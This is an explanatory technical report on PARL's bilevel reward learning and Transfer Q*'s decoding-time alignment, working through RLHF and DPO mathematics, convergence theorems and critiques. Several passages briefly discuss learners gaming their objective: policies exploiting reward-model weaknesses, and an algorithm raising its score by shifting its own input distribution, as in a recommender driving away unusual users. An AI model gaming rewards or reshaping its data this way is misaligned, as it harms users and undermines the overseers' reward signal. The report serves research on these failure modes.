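# PARL and Transfer Q*: Furong Huang's work on bilevel reward learning and alignment at decoding time

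## Background: learning from human preferences, and where distribution shift enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a reward model learns from their choices to score outputs, and further training pushes the system towards high scores. Two papers from overlapping teams each address a weak point in this method. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) studies how to learn the reward when the system being trained also produces the outputs that people compare. *Transfer Q\** (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) steers an already trained language model towards a chosen reward as it generates text, without changing the model.

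Furong Huang, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, came to the United States from China in 2010 for a doctorate. Her background was in electrical engineering, and she recalls in the University of Maryland's *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably* that she had never heard of machine learning until her adviser suggested a course in it. She is the last author of PARL, the position that usually marks the senior researcher, and shares the senior role on Transfer Q* with Amrit Singh Bedi of the University of Central Florida. Souradip Chakraborty, one of Huang's doctoral students, is first author of PARL and joint first author of Transfer Q* with Soumya Suvra Ghosal.

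In *Alignment on the Fly*, a workshop talk in Singapore, Huang (2025) gave largely practical reasons for wanting to align models without retraining them. She would like a model with 400 billion parameters, but the most she can afford to train is one with 7 billion, "if I'm lucky". Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, and individual users have their own preferences, but nobody can train a separate model for each. PARL starts with safety. In its example, a self-driving car is rewarded only for arriving quickly, so training produces a fast and dangerous driver.

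Chakraborty's (2025) doctoral proposal, *A Principled Approach to AI Alignment*, presents PARL's approach as an answer to "distribution shift in online alignment" and Transfer Q* as an answer to the cost of personalising a model. However, both papers claim to deal with distribution shift, though the term means something different in each. Distinguishing the two meanings requires some technical background.

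### The feedback loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks its next action) so as to collect more. Somebody has to supply the reward. In a video game the score will do. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the harder case of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensor readings would capture success, and a rough guess may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. A person can still recognise the better of two attempts, so they learned the reward from comparisons, in a loop of three steps:

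1. Train the policy to maximise the current reward model.
2. Take pairs of short clips from the policy's trajectories, the records of its runs, and ask a person which clip is better.
3. Refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and go back to the start.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. The agent learned most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried, with no more than about five hours of human time per task. People judged less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. The three steps ran side by side, so people kept comparing new clips as the policy changed. These fresh comparisons improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

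Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Here r(A) is the total reward of option A. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is 1.39 higher than the other option's, the odds of preferring A are about four to one, because exp(1.39) ≈ 4, so the probability is about 80%. Twice that difference gives 94%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make people's recorded choices most probable.

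The formula describes an idealised judge whose chance of error approaches zero as the reward gap between the options grows. Real raters make some mistakes at a constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This assumption lowers the 80% above to 77% and caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the reward gap.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves every prediction the same, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward. One of the most widely used shortcuts in the field depends on this limitation.

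### The penalty for drifting, and what DPO does with it

For a language model, the trajectory is a full response y to a prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers, producing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They sample pairs of responses from it, collect people's preferences between them, fit a reward model, and then train the policy against that reward model. Developers often don't repeat these steps, so the comparisons form a fixed set in which every response came from the SFT model.

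Training then moves the policy away from the SFT model, perhaps towards responses unlike any that a person has judged, where the reward model's scores may mean little. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise over ρ:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(ρ ‖ ρ_sft)

The policy ρ assigns a probability to each full response, and E is the average over responses drawn from ρ. The KL divergence, which is the average of log(ρ(y|x)/ρ_sft(y|x)) over the same responses, measures how far ρ departs from the SFT model ρ_sft. β sets how strongly that departure is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

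This problem has an exact solution:

ρ(y|x) = ρ_sft(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side ρ_r. A little algebra turns the objective into −β · KL(ρ ‖ ρ_r) + β · log Z(x). The last term does not involve ρ, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the best choice is ρ = ρ_r.

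The optimal policy is the SFT model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the SFT model gives a dull answer with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The good answer's probability rises to 0.23 with β = 1 and to 0.86 with β = 0.25. A response that has zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero whatever its reward.

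The solution is hard to use directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets round this by reading the equation backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β · log[ρ(y|x)/ρ_sft(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, and the formula recovers that reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term containing Z(x) cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can be used to predict people's preferences. DPO adjusts the policy until those predictions fit the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. If β = 1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that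 of the other, the implied reward difference is log 4, or 1.39, and the predicted probability of the preference is 80%.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement-learning approach. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. Transfer Q* depends on DPO both for the ready-made aligned models it borrows and for the backwards reading of the equation, which links a model trained on one reward to the ideal model for another.

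### Decoding and the Q-function

The methods above all change a model's weights. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and intervene during decoding, when the model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from its output probabilities. The simplest such method is best-of-N, which samples N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Developers now combine the two approaches. In a 2025 talk for the session *Optimization as the Engine of Generative AI* at ICCOPT, an optimisation conference, Theertha Suresh called alignment a critical step in training modern models and reported growing use of best-of-N, controlled decoding and tree search in place of ordinary sampling. Standard RLHF prepares a model for ordinary sampling, so training and use no longer match. By 2026, Huang's work had moved further in this direction. Huang's invited ICLR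 talk, *Rethinking Test-Time Thinking*, presented a reward model that guides each token directly. It also reported that extra reasoning steps at decoding time can lower performance because they make the outputs more variable.

Steering a model token by token is difficult because the reward model scores whole responses, not partial ones. The Q-function can instead score each candidate next token by giving the expected final reward if the model chooses that token and then follows a given policy to the end. Its value under the best possible policy is called Q*.

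The value of a token depends on the policy that completes the sentence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the target reward is higher for answers that also correct the common mistake. The token "Canberra" gives a correct but curt answer, with a reward of 0.6. The token "not" can lead to "not Sydney, as many people think, but Canberra", with a reward of 1, or to a muddled or false sentence, with a reward of 0. If the SFT model finishes the sentence well only 40% of the time after "not", the Q-value of "not" under that model is 0.4, so "Canberra" looks like the better choice. The best policy would finish well every time, so under that policy "not" has a Q-value of 1 and is the better choice.

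### Three gaps under one name

Distribution shift is generally a mismatch between the data or policy used to estimate something and the data or policy the estimate is applied to. Authors apply the term to different problems. Rafailov and colleagues use it for a technical problem with public datasets, where the model that wrote the responses may be unavailable and DPO has to use a substitute as its reference. In PARL and Transfer Q*, it covers three larger gaps.

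PARL addresses how the comparison data depends on the reward. The reward determines which policy training will produce, the policy determines which trajectories people see, and their judgements of those trajectories determine the next reward. Chakraborty and colleagues object that step 3 of the loop ignores this dependence and refits the reward as though the comparisons were fixed. For example, a robot might be meant to open a door, but its early reward mostly favours being near the handle. The policy hovers by the handle, so people compare clips of hovering. A change to the reward that made the robot pull the handle would also change the clips, but the refitting step does not account for that.

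The 2017 loop already collected new comparisons as the policy changed, and its inventors reported that this helped. PARL argues that the loop's reward update still failed to account for the reward's effect on future data, and proposes treating reward learning and policy training as two nested optimisation problems. This objection does not apply unchanged to the usual language-model procedure, where all the comparisons come from the SFT model and do not depend on the policy being trained. The danger there is the one that the KL penalty guards against.

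Computing Q* directly requires completions from the best policy, which nobody has. An earlier method, controlled decoding, by Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues, uses completions from the SFT model instead, and Chakraborty and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the resulting distribution shift. This is the error in the Australian example, where 0.4 was used in place of 1. Transfer Q* proposes taking completions from a baseline model that has already been aligned, for instance with DPO. These completions should be closer to those of the best policy. The baseline is still a substitute, because its training included a KL penalty, whereas Q* refers to a policy that maximises reward without one.

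Borrowing a model can also introduce a gap between rewards, because the baseline model may have learned from a reward other than the target reward, which decoding is meant to maximise. Suppose its training favoured brevity, so nine times in ten it follows "not" with "Sydney" and a full stop. That sentence doesn't name the capital, so its target reward is zero, and the estimated value of "not" falls to 0.1, a worse estimate than the SFT model's. Transfer Q* has a separate variant for this case, which reweights the baseline's completions towards those with higher target reward.

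These gaps need separate remedies. A reward learned with PARL's correction could still guide a language model badly if the completions came from the wrong policy. Transfer Q* takes the target reward as given, so even a perfect estimate of Q* would reflect every fault in that reward.

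## PARL: learning a reward from data that the policy itself produces

Chakraborty and colleagues treat the feedback loop as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the objective of one problem (the upper level) depends on the solution of another (the lower level). In PARL the upper level sets the reward parameters ν. The lower level finds θ*(ν), the parameters of the best policy for the resulting reward r_ν:

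upper level: maximise over ν:  G(ν, θ*(ν)) = E[U_ν(τ)] + Z(ν)

lower level: θ*(ν) = the θ that maximises V(ν, θ)

V is the expected total of the reward r_ν, with later rewards discounted, under a policy with parameters θ. U_ν(τ) is the designer's score for a trajectory τ, and E averages over trajectories from the policy with parameters θ*(ν). Z is an optional extra term, such as a penalty on extreme reward parameters.

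In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm carries components to a workbench, and a designer chooses where to put the bench. The reward is higher when the arm is closer to the bench's position ν and lower when the arm moves faster. The designer wants to save energy, so U is minus the product of the arm's angular acceleration and angular velocity, summed over the run. The designer cannot steer the arm directly, but moving the bench changes what the arm learns to do and therefore how much energy it uses.

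Most methods for bilevel optimisation assume that the upper level averages over data whose distribution does not depend on the lower level. In PARL, the data are the policy's own trajectories, so their distribution does depend on it. Chakraborty and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on this kind of problem, and it did not concern reinforcement learning.

### The gradient

Write p(τ; θ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces trajectory τ. The average in G is then a sum of U_ν(τ) · p(τ; θ*(ν)) over all trajectories, and ν appears in both factors. The product rule, with the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, gives

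∇G = E[∇U_ν(τ)] + E[U_ν(τ) · ∇log p(τ; θ*(ν))] + ∇Z(ν)

where every derivative is with respect to ν. The part containing ∇U_ν, call it the direct term, measures how a new reward changes the scores of the trajectories already collected. The part containing ∇log p, the data term, measures how a new reward changes the policy and hence which trajectories turn up. The reward has no effect on the starting state or on the physics of the environment, so ∇log p reduces to a sum, over the steps of the trajectory, of the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities.

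In the workbench example, the direct term is zero because the energy formula does not contain the bench's position, so the whole gradient comes from the data term. A designer who treated the arm's trajectories as fixed would see no reason to move the bench.

The data term requires the hypergradient ∇θ*(ν), the rate at which the best policy's parameters move as the reward changes. There is usually no formula for θ*(ν), but the implicit function theorem supplies its derivative anyway. At the best policy the slope of V with respect to θ is zero. It must still be zero after a small change in ν, because θ*(ν) moves to the new optimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ν gives

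∇²_νθ V + ∇θ*(ν) · ∇²_θ V = 0,  so  ∇θ*(ν) = −∇²_νθ V · (∇²_θ V)⁻¹

The mixed derivative ∇²_νθ V measures how much a change in reward changes the slope of the value function at the old optimum. The Hessian ∇²_θ V, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to θ, measures how sharply the function curves there. For example, if V = νθ − 2θ², the best θ is ν/4. The mixed derivative is 1 and the second derivative is −4, so the formula gives 1/4, which matches the derivative of ν/4 with respect to ν.

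The algorithm, A-PARL, repeats the following steps for T rounds:

1. Hold the reward fixed and improve the policy with K steps of policy gradient, estimating each step from a batch of sampled trajectories.
2. Treat the resulting policy as if it were the best one, and compute the hypergradient and the gradient of G from it.
3. Move the reward parameters one step along that gradient.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation because of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues also used first-order approximations in their robot experiments.

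### Does ordinary RLHF use the wrong objective?

RLHF becomes a special case when the designer's score is the reward model's success in predicting people's choices. The upper level draws two trajectories from the policy, a person compares them, and the score is

f = y · log P_ν(τ₀ preferred) + (1 − y) · log P_ν(τ₁ preferred)

where y is 1 if the person chose τ₀ and 0 otherwise, and P_ν is the Bradley–Terry probability. The direct term is now the ordinary gradient for fitting a reward model. The data term is the average of f · [∇log p(τ₀) + ∇log p(τ₁)]. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that existing RLHF methods, which leave it out, have an "incorrect objective" for learning the reward, and they attribute misaligned policies to the omission.

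The score f is never positive, and better predictions bring it closer to zero. The data term therefore pushes the reward towards policies that produce easily predicted comparisons, which is a different goal from learning what people want.

An example with two actions, worked out for this report rather than taken from the PARL paper, shows the difference. Action A has reward ν and action B has reward 0. People prefer A to B 80% of the time, so the true ν is log 4, or about 1.39. The two actions in each pair are drawn independently from the policy, and a coin flip labels identical pairs. The lower level includes an entropy bonus, which favors policies that spread their choices, so the best policy chooses A with probability P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−ν)). PARL's lower level has no such bonus. Without one, any positive ν would make the policy choose A every time, and the comparisons would contain no information.

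The Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B equals P(A), written q here. A mixed pair has an expected score of 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. An identical pair scores log ½ whatever the reward. Refitting the reward on fixed data therefore gives the true value, ν = 1.39, for any policy that produces some mixed pairs.

PARL's objective also counts how often each kind of pair occurs:

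G(ν) = 2q(1 − q) · [0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q)] + [1 − 2q(1 − q)] · log ½

This function peaks at ν ≈ 0.95, where q ≈ 0.72.

| Reward ν | P(A) | Share of mixed pairs | Average score on mixed pairs | PARL's objective G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.622 |
| 1.39 (true) | 0.80 | 32% | −0.500 | −0.631 |

Mixed pairs are easier to predict than coin flips, and a less decided policy produces more of them. Lowering the reward below its true value slightly reduces accuracy on each mixed pair but raises their share from 32% to 40%, so the average score improves. At the true reward, the direct term is zero, while the data term is about −0.037 and pulls the reward down. The resulting reward is 31% too small, and a policy trained on it picks the preferred action less often, though the extra mixed pairs might be useful as data.

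The result does not depend only on the coin flips. Discarding identical pairs would remove the bias with two actions, but with three it would generally return, because the policy would still influence whether people mostly compared actions of similar or very different quality. But if some setting of the reward model matches people's true preferences, that setting gives the best possible prediction for every pair, however often each pair occurs. The ordinary fit then needs no correction for the policy's influence, provided the data cover the comparisons that matter.

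David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike described this kind of incentive in a 2020 paper on hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift. A learning algorithm can raise its score by changing the distribution of its inputs instead of predicting them better. For example, a recommender system could improve its accuracy by driving away users with unusual tastes. In their experiments, adding an outer loop of meta-learning (learning how to learn) could activate an incentive of this kind that had previously had no effect. PARL also has an outer loop, but its incentive is explicit, because its update includes a data term that computes the gain from changing the data and moves the reward in that direction.

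These objections to the data term do not apply when the upper level scores the policy's behaviour by a standard of its own. *Principal-Driven Reward Design and Agent Policy Alignment via Bilevel-RL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), a workshop forerunner of PARL, described the framework as a principal designing the reward of an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. Its examples include a government that sets taxes to maximise social welfare while households decide how much to work and consume. A government that ignored the households' response would choose the wrong taxes. For RLHF, the corresponding upper objective would be people's satisfaction with the policy's behaviour, which nobody can write down.

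Unlike the reward model in the two-action case, real reward models cannot represent every preference and learn from limited data, so the best fit depends on which pairs people compare. Collecting comparisons from the current policy, as the 2017 loop did, concentrates the model's accuracy on the behavior that policy produces. The data term may help or hurt in such cases, because its derivation does not ensure that the most predictable comparisons come from the best-behaved policy.

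### What the convergence theorem covers

The paper's main theorem concerns whether A-PARL reaches a solution of its upper-level problem. Under four assumptions,

(1/T) · Σ ‖∇G(ν_t, θ*(ν_t))‖² ≤ C/T

where the sum runs over the T rounds and C is a constant that depends on the starting point, the step sizes and the smoothness of the problem. The average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so halving the typical size of the gradient takes about four times as many rounds.

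Because step 2 of the algorithm uses an imperfect policy, the trajectories come from the wrong distribution and the hypergradient is slightly off. Both errors are at most proportional to the distance between the current policy's parameters and θ*(ν). The proof assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the slope of V is steep whenever V is far from its maximum, so each policy gradient step reduces this distance by at least a fixed percentage. If the number of policy steps grows by one each round, the errors add up to a finite total, and dividing by T gives the bound.

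The algorithm approaches a stationary point of G, where small changes in ν no longer improve G to first order. This point need not be the best reward. In the two-action case, G is stationary at its peak at 0.95 but not at the true reward, so faster convergence would only reach the biased value sooner.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the result as a sample complexity bound, which normally limits the amount of data required. But the analysis assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, with no sampling error, so the theorem bounds only the number of reward updates. It does not count policy steps, which start at one in the first round and increase by one each round, for a total of 5,050 over 100 rounds.

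The assumptions about the lower level are more troublesome. The best θ must be unique, and every eigenvalue of the Hessian must stay at least a fixed distance from zero so that the inverse exists. PARL argues in an appendix that softmax policies, which turn a list of numbers called logits into probabilities, meet the eigenvalue condition if a matrix built from their input features is invertible. That matrix is invertible in the simplest version, where each action has its own logit. But adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the value function is flat in that direction. The best θ is therefore not unique, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero.

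Fixing one logit at zero removes the flat direction, but there may still be no finite best θ to differentiate. With two actions, no entropy bonus and a positive ν, the value V = ν/(1 + e^(−θ)) keeps rising as θ grows. Adding an entropy bonus gives a finite optimum, θ* = ν, and the implicit formula then correctly gives a hypergradient of 1, but the bonus changes the lower-level problem that PARL states.

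Chakraborty and colleagues also say that their rate does not require strong convexity at the lower level (here, that V curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount). The eigenvalue condition seems to reintroduce that requirement. It excludes values around zero, and the eigenvalues vary continuously with θ, so they cannot change sign within a connected region where the condition holds. Since they are all negative at the best policy, they must be negative throughout any such region that contains it.

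### Penalties instead of Hessians

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, also argue that PARL needs a strongly convex lower level and that reinforcement learning does not provide one. They say the implicit gradient is not well defined in general. The bilevel analysis also needs the PL condition to hold uniformly as the reward changes, and they question whether it does.

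Their alternative updates the reward and the policy together and charges a penalty when the policy is not the best one for the current reward:

minimise over ν and θ:  L(ν, θ) + λ · [max over θ′ of V(ν, θ′) − V(ν, θ)]

L is the upper-level loss, which for RLHF is minus the average of f. The bracket is the gap between the highest achievable reward and the current policy's reward, so it is zero only when the policy is optimal. Its derivative with respect to ν is simple to estimate by running the current policy and a nearly optimal one and comparing how their rewards change with ν. This calculation needs no Hessian, but each round still requires approximately solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

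The drawback is that λ has to be large, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to it. If L always lies between −½ and ½, guaranteeing that an exact solution comes within 0.01 of the maximum reward requires a λ of 100. Shen and colleagues prove convergence, again to a stationary point. For some of their results, they add a regulariser to the lower level, which makes the best policy unique, much as the entropy bonus did above.

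They tested the method on three Atari games, using the true game score to generate preferences. On Seaquest it matched the final return of the 2017 algorithm and trained more stably, and on BeamRider and MsPacman it achieved higher returns. However, the method's upper objective for RLHF is the same as PARL's, and its exact solution to the two-action problem also approaches 0.95 as λ grows.

In 2025 Gaur, Singh and colleagues, including PARL co-author Bedi, published *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, which gives what they describe as the first true sample complexity bound for bilevel reinforcement learning. The required number of samples grows as ε⁻³, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes eight times the data. The proof covers continuous states and actions but still relies on the PL condition. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for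 Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, replaces the nested loops with a single loop that updates everything using only first derivatives and, again, a penalty.

### SAIL: one level for language models

For language models, the lower-level problem has an exact solution, which Huang's group used to avoid computing the hypergradient. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), with Huang as last author, states that PARL's approximations to the hypergradient "can be arbitrarily bad" and that exact second derivatives are infeasible to compute for models with billions of parameters.

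They use the identity behind DPO, which expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Substituting that expression for the reward in the upper level leaves a single problem whose only parameters are those of the language model ρ. The objective looks like DPO's, except that the responses come from the model being trained, not a fixed dataset. Shen and colleagues note the same link for a special case with one-step decisions.

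The gradient again has two parts. The first is the usual DPO gradient, computed on fresh responses. The second is a new form of PARL's data term, which raises the probability of pairs whose outcome the model's implied reward predicts well, relative to pairs it predicts badly. Computing it takes only first derivatives of the model's log-probabilities.

The simplification is exact, so it preserves the incentive. In the two-action case with β = 1 and an SFT model that gives A and B equal probability, the KL penalty acts as the entropy bonus and SAIL's objective is identical to G(ν). Its maximum is again at P(A) ≈ 0.72, whereas ordinary DPO on a fixed set of comparisons would give 0.80.

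Ding and colleagues also developed a version of SAIL that starts from an existing preference dataset and generates further preference labels itself, so neither people nor a model standing in for them need to label each new pair. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, SAIL had higher win rates than DPO and outperformed earlier iterative methods with little extra computation. Its lead over DPO does not by itself show that the added gradient term helps, because SAIL also uses fresh responses and DPO does not.

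## Transfer Q*: steering a model token by token without changing its weights

SAIL still trains the language model that it aligns. Transfer Q* leaves the weights alone and changes how the model chooses each token. Let s be the prompt plus the text so far, and z a candidate for the next token. Chakraborty and colleagues start from an ideal rule:

π(z|s) = π_sft(z|s) · exp(Q*(s, z)/α) / C(s)

Here π_sft(z|s) is the SFT model's probability for the token, and C(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the KL-regularised solution again, applied to a single token instead of a whole response. It maximises the average Q* minus α times the KL divergence from the SFT model's next-token probabilities, so a smaller α gives the Q-values more influence.

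The SFT probabilities are easy to obtain, but Q* is defined with the best possible policy writing the rest of the response. Anyone who had that policy could generate responses with it directly, so every practical method uses a substitute for Q*.

### Two earlier substitutes

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the expected reward when the SFT model finishes the response. They train a second model in advance, a prefix scorer, to predict this reward from a partial response, so they don't have to generate the endings while answering a user. One way to train the scorer is to sample many responses from the SFT model, score them, and fit the scorer to the final reward at every position. Another is to make its prediction for each partial response match the average of its predictions one token later, using the true reward once the response is complete.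 This second method can also use responses from another source.

The prefix scorer's output replaces Q* in the rule during decoding. Mudgal and colleagues also describe a blockwise version, which samples several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats from there.

Controlled decoding optimizes a one-token objective, in which the SFT model writes everything after the next token, rather than aiming at Q*. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is exactly optimal for this objective, and they acknowledge that the objective is more restrictive than RLHF's, which covers the whole response. The restriction matters when a token is good only if a competent model continues it. In the example about Australia's capital, "not" is such a token, and the SFT model continues it well 40% of the time.

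ARGS avoids predicting the ending at all. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most likely next tokens, append each to the text so far, and run the reward model on the unfinished result:

score(z) = LM(z|s) + w · r(s, z)

LM(z|s) is the language model's raw output for the token, and w is a weight. ARGS then picks the highest-scoring token or samples in proportion to the exponentiated scores. Adding w · r to the raw output multiplies the token's probability by exp(w · r), so ARGS follows the same rule as above, with the score of the partial text in place of Q* and w in place of 1/α.

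However, developers usually train reward models only on full responses, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues point out in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Unlike "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the partial response "The capital of Australia is not" looks like a broken answer, and nothing in this training teaches a reward model to score it by what could follow. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose and then fell as the weight w increased, and they suspected that large weights favour short-term reward.

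### Direct transfer

Transfer Q* generates the endings, but with a better writer than the SFT model. In direct transfer, the baseline model has already learned from the target reward. At each position, Algorithm 1 of the paper does the following:

1. Take 10 candidate tokens from the baseline model.
2. For each candidate, let the baseline model write the rest of the response.
3. Score each finished response with the target reward model.
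4. Multiply each candidate's probability under the baseline by exp(score/α), and rescale the results to add up to one.
5. Sample the next token from these new probabilities, throw the endings away, and start again.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with baseline probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their completed responses score 0.2 and 0.9. With α = 1, the value used in the experiments, the products are 0.6 · e^0.2 ≈ 0.73 and 0.4 · e^0.9 ≈ 0.98. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.43 and 0.57, so the second token is now more likely than the first. With α = 0.1, the second token's probability is about 0.999.

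There is a good argument for using the baseline's endings that the paper does not spell out. If the baseline is the exact KL-regularised solution for the target reward, then after any partial text its endings are the SFT model's endings, reweighted towards higher reward. Their average reward is therefore at least as high as the SFT model's and cannot exceed Q*. In the Australian example, with β = 0.5, the baseline would finish well after "not" about 83% of the time instead of 40%. This raises the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.83, above the 0.6 for "Canberra".

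The ideal rule adjusts the SFT model's probabilities, but the algorithm doesn't use the SFT model. It takes the candidate tokens, their probabilities and their completions from the baseline model, and α limits how far the output departs from the baseline. Direct transfer therefore pushes an aligned model further towards a reward it was already trained on.

Scoring each candidate by a single ending also gives a noisy estimate. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one has endings that always score 0.6 while the other has endings that score 0 or 1 with equal chance. With exact averages and α = 0.1, the riskier token should be chosen 27% of the time. With one random ending per token, it is chosen about 49% of the time, because it is almost always chosen when its ending scores 1.

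The two versions of the paper differ on the algorithm's last step, and the difference matters for the theorem. In the May 2024 version, the algorithm samples the next token, as above. In the final NeurIPS version, it takes the token with the highest value of score/α + log π_BL(z|s), where π_BL is the baseline's probability.

### Indirect transfer

Often nobody has released a model trained on the target reward r, but there is a baseline model trained on another reward, r_BL. In that case, Transfer Q* uses the identity behind DPO to recover r_BL from the baseline's probabilities.

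The baseline ρ_BL and the ideal model for the target reward, ρ_r, are both reweighted versions of the same SFT model. Dividing one by the other gives

ρ_r(y|x) ∝ ρ_BL(y|x) · exp[(r(x, y) − r_BL(x, y))/β]

Transfer Q* can therefore sample the endings from the baseline and weight each one by the exponential factor. This is importance sampling, a standard way of estimating an average under one distribution using samples from another.

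Substituting the DPO expression for the baseline's reward, r_BL, makes the factor proportional to exp(r/β) · ρ_sft/ρ_BL. The method therefore needs the probabilities of the SFT model and the baseline, but no separate copy of r_BL.

In the Australian example, a baseline trained for brevity gave the good ending only 10% of the time, against 40% for the SFT model. With β = 0.5, the good ending is weighted by (0.4/0.1) · e² ≈ 29.6 and the bad one by 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. Reweighting raises the average reward from 0.1 to 0.83, which is what a baseline trained on the target reward would have given. But this is the average over many endings. A single sampled ending is the bad one nine times in ten, and since its reward is zero, the estimate is then zero whatever the weight.

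The factors are also unstable. If the target reward exceeds the baseline's by 0.5, the factor is 2.7 with β = 0.5 and 148 with β = 0.1, so a few endings can dominate the estimate. The instability grows with response length because differences between the SFT model and the baseline multiply over tokens. If they differ by 0.1 in log-probability per token, always in the same direction, the ratio of their probabilities reaches about 22,000 after 100 tokens.

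Another problem is that the "∝" sign leaves out a constant. Correct weights average one over the baseline's endings, so each factor has to be divided by the average factor. Chakraborty and colleagues show in an appendix that for whole responses the constant is the ratio of two sums over every possible response, but they give no way to compute it. Algorithm 1 needs the constant for the endings that follow each candidate token, and its value differs between candidates.

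The constant does not cancel out. The algorithm multiplies the reward by the weight and puts the product into an exponent, so a weight that is ten times too large has the same effect as an α that is ten times too small. The usual remedy is to draw several endings per token and divide each ending's factor by the average. With only one ending, as in Algorithm 1, this division always gives a weight of exactly one, which makes indirect transfer the same as direct transfer.

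Using one weighted ending also makes the result depend on the zero point of the reward scale, which comparisons cannot determine. Suppose the endings of two tokens have target rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, the baseline's reward is 0.4 for both, and β = 0.1. The weighting factors are about 148 and 0.14. Multiplying them by the target rewards gives about 134 and 0.03, so the first token scores higher. Subtracting 1 from every target reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ratio of the factors, but the products become −15 and −0.1, so the second token scores higher. Averages over many properly weighted endings would not have this problem.

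The algorithm also differs from the derivation in another way. The equation for indirect transfer limits the departure from ρ_r's next-token probabilities. Those probabilities are unavailable, so Algorithm 1 uses the baseline's instead.

### The theorem and what it guarantees

Theorem 1 has two parts. The first concerns the gap between the highest achievable expected reward and the expected reward of Transfer Q*:

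gap(x) ≤ β · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_sft) − α · h(x)

ρ* is the policy that maximises reward with no penalty. The quantity h(x), which is never negative, adds up the KL divergences between the decoding rule and the baseline over all positions in the response. The second part limits how far the method drifts from the SFT model. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and responses have T tokens, then

KL(ρ_TQ ‖ ρ_sft) ≤ (1/β + T/α) · r_max

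where ρ_TQ is the distribution of responses that Transfer Q* produces.

The proof of the first part compares ρ* with the baseline, then the baseline with the decoding rule. The baseline maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence from the SFT model, so ρ* cannot score higher on that objective. Rearranging shows that the baseline's expected reward is at most β · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_sft) below the maximum. At every token, the decoding rule maximises the estimated value minus α times its divergence from the baseline. Matching the baseline would incur no penalty, so any departure from it must raise the estimated value by at least the penalty. Summing these minimum gains over the response gives α · h(x).

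For the second part, the exponential factor can raise any token's log-probability by at most r_max/α, or T · r_max/α over T tokens. The baseline's own training adds at most r_max/β.

The theorem covers only direct transfer. It assumes a perfectly optimised baseline and exact expected rewards, whereas the algorithm estimates those rewards from one sampled ending per token. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call the extension to finite samples standard.

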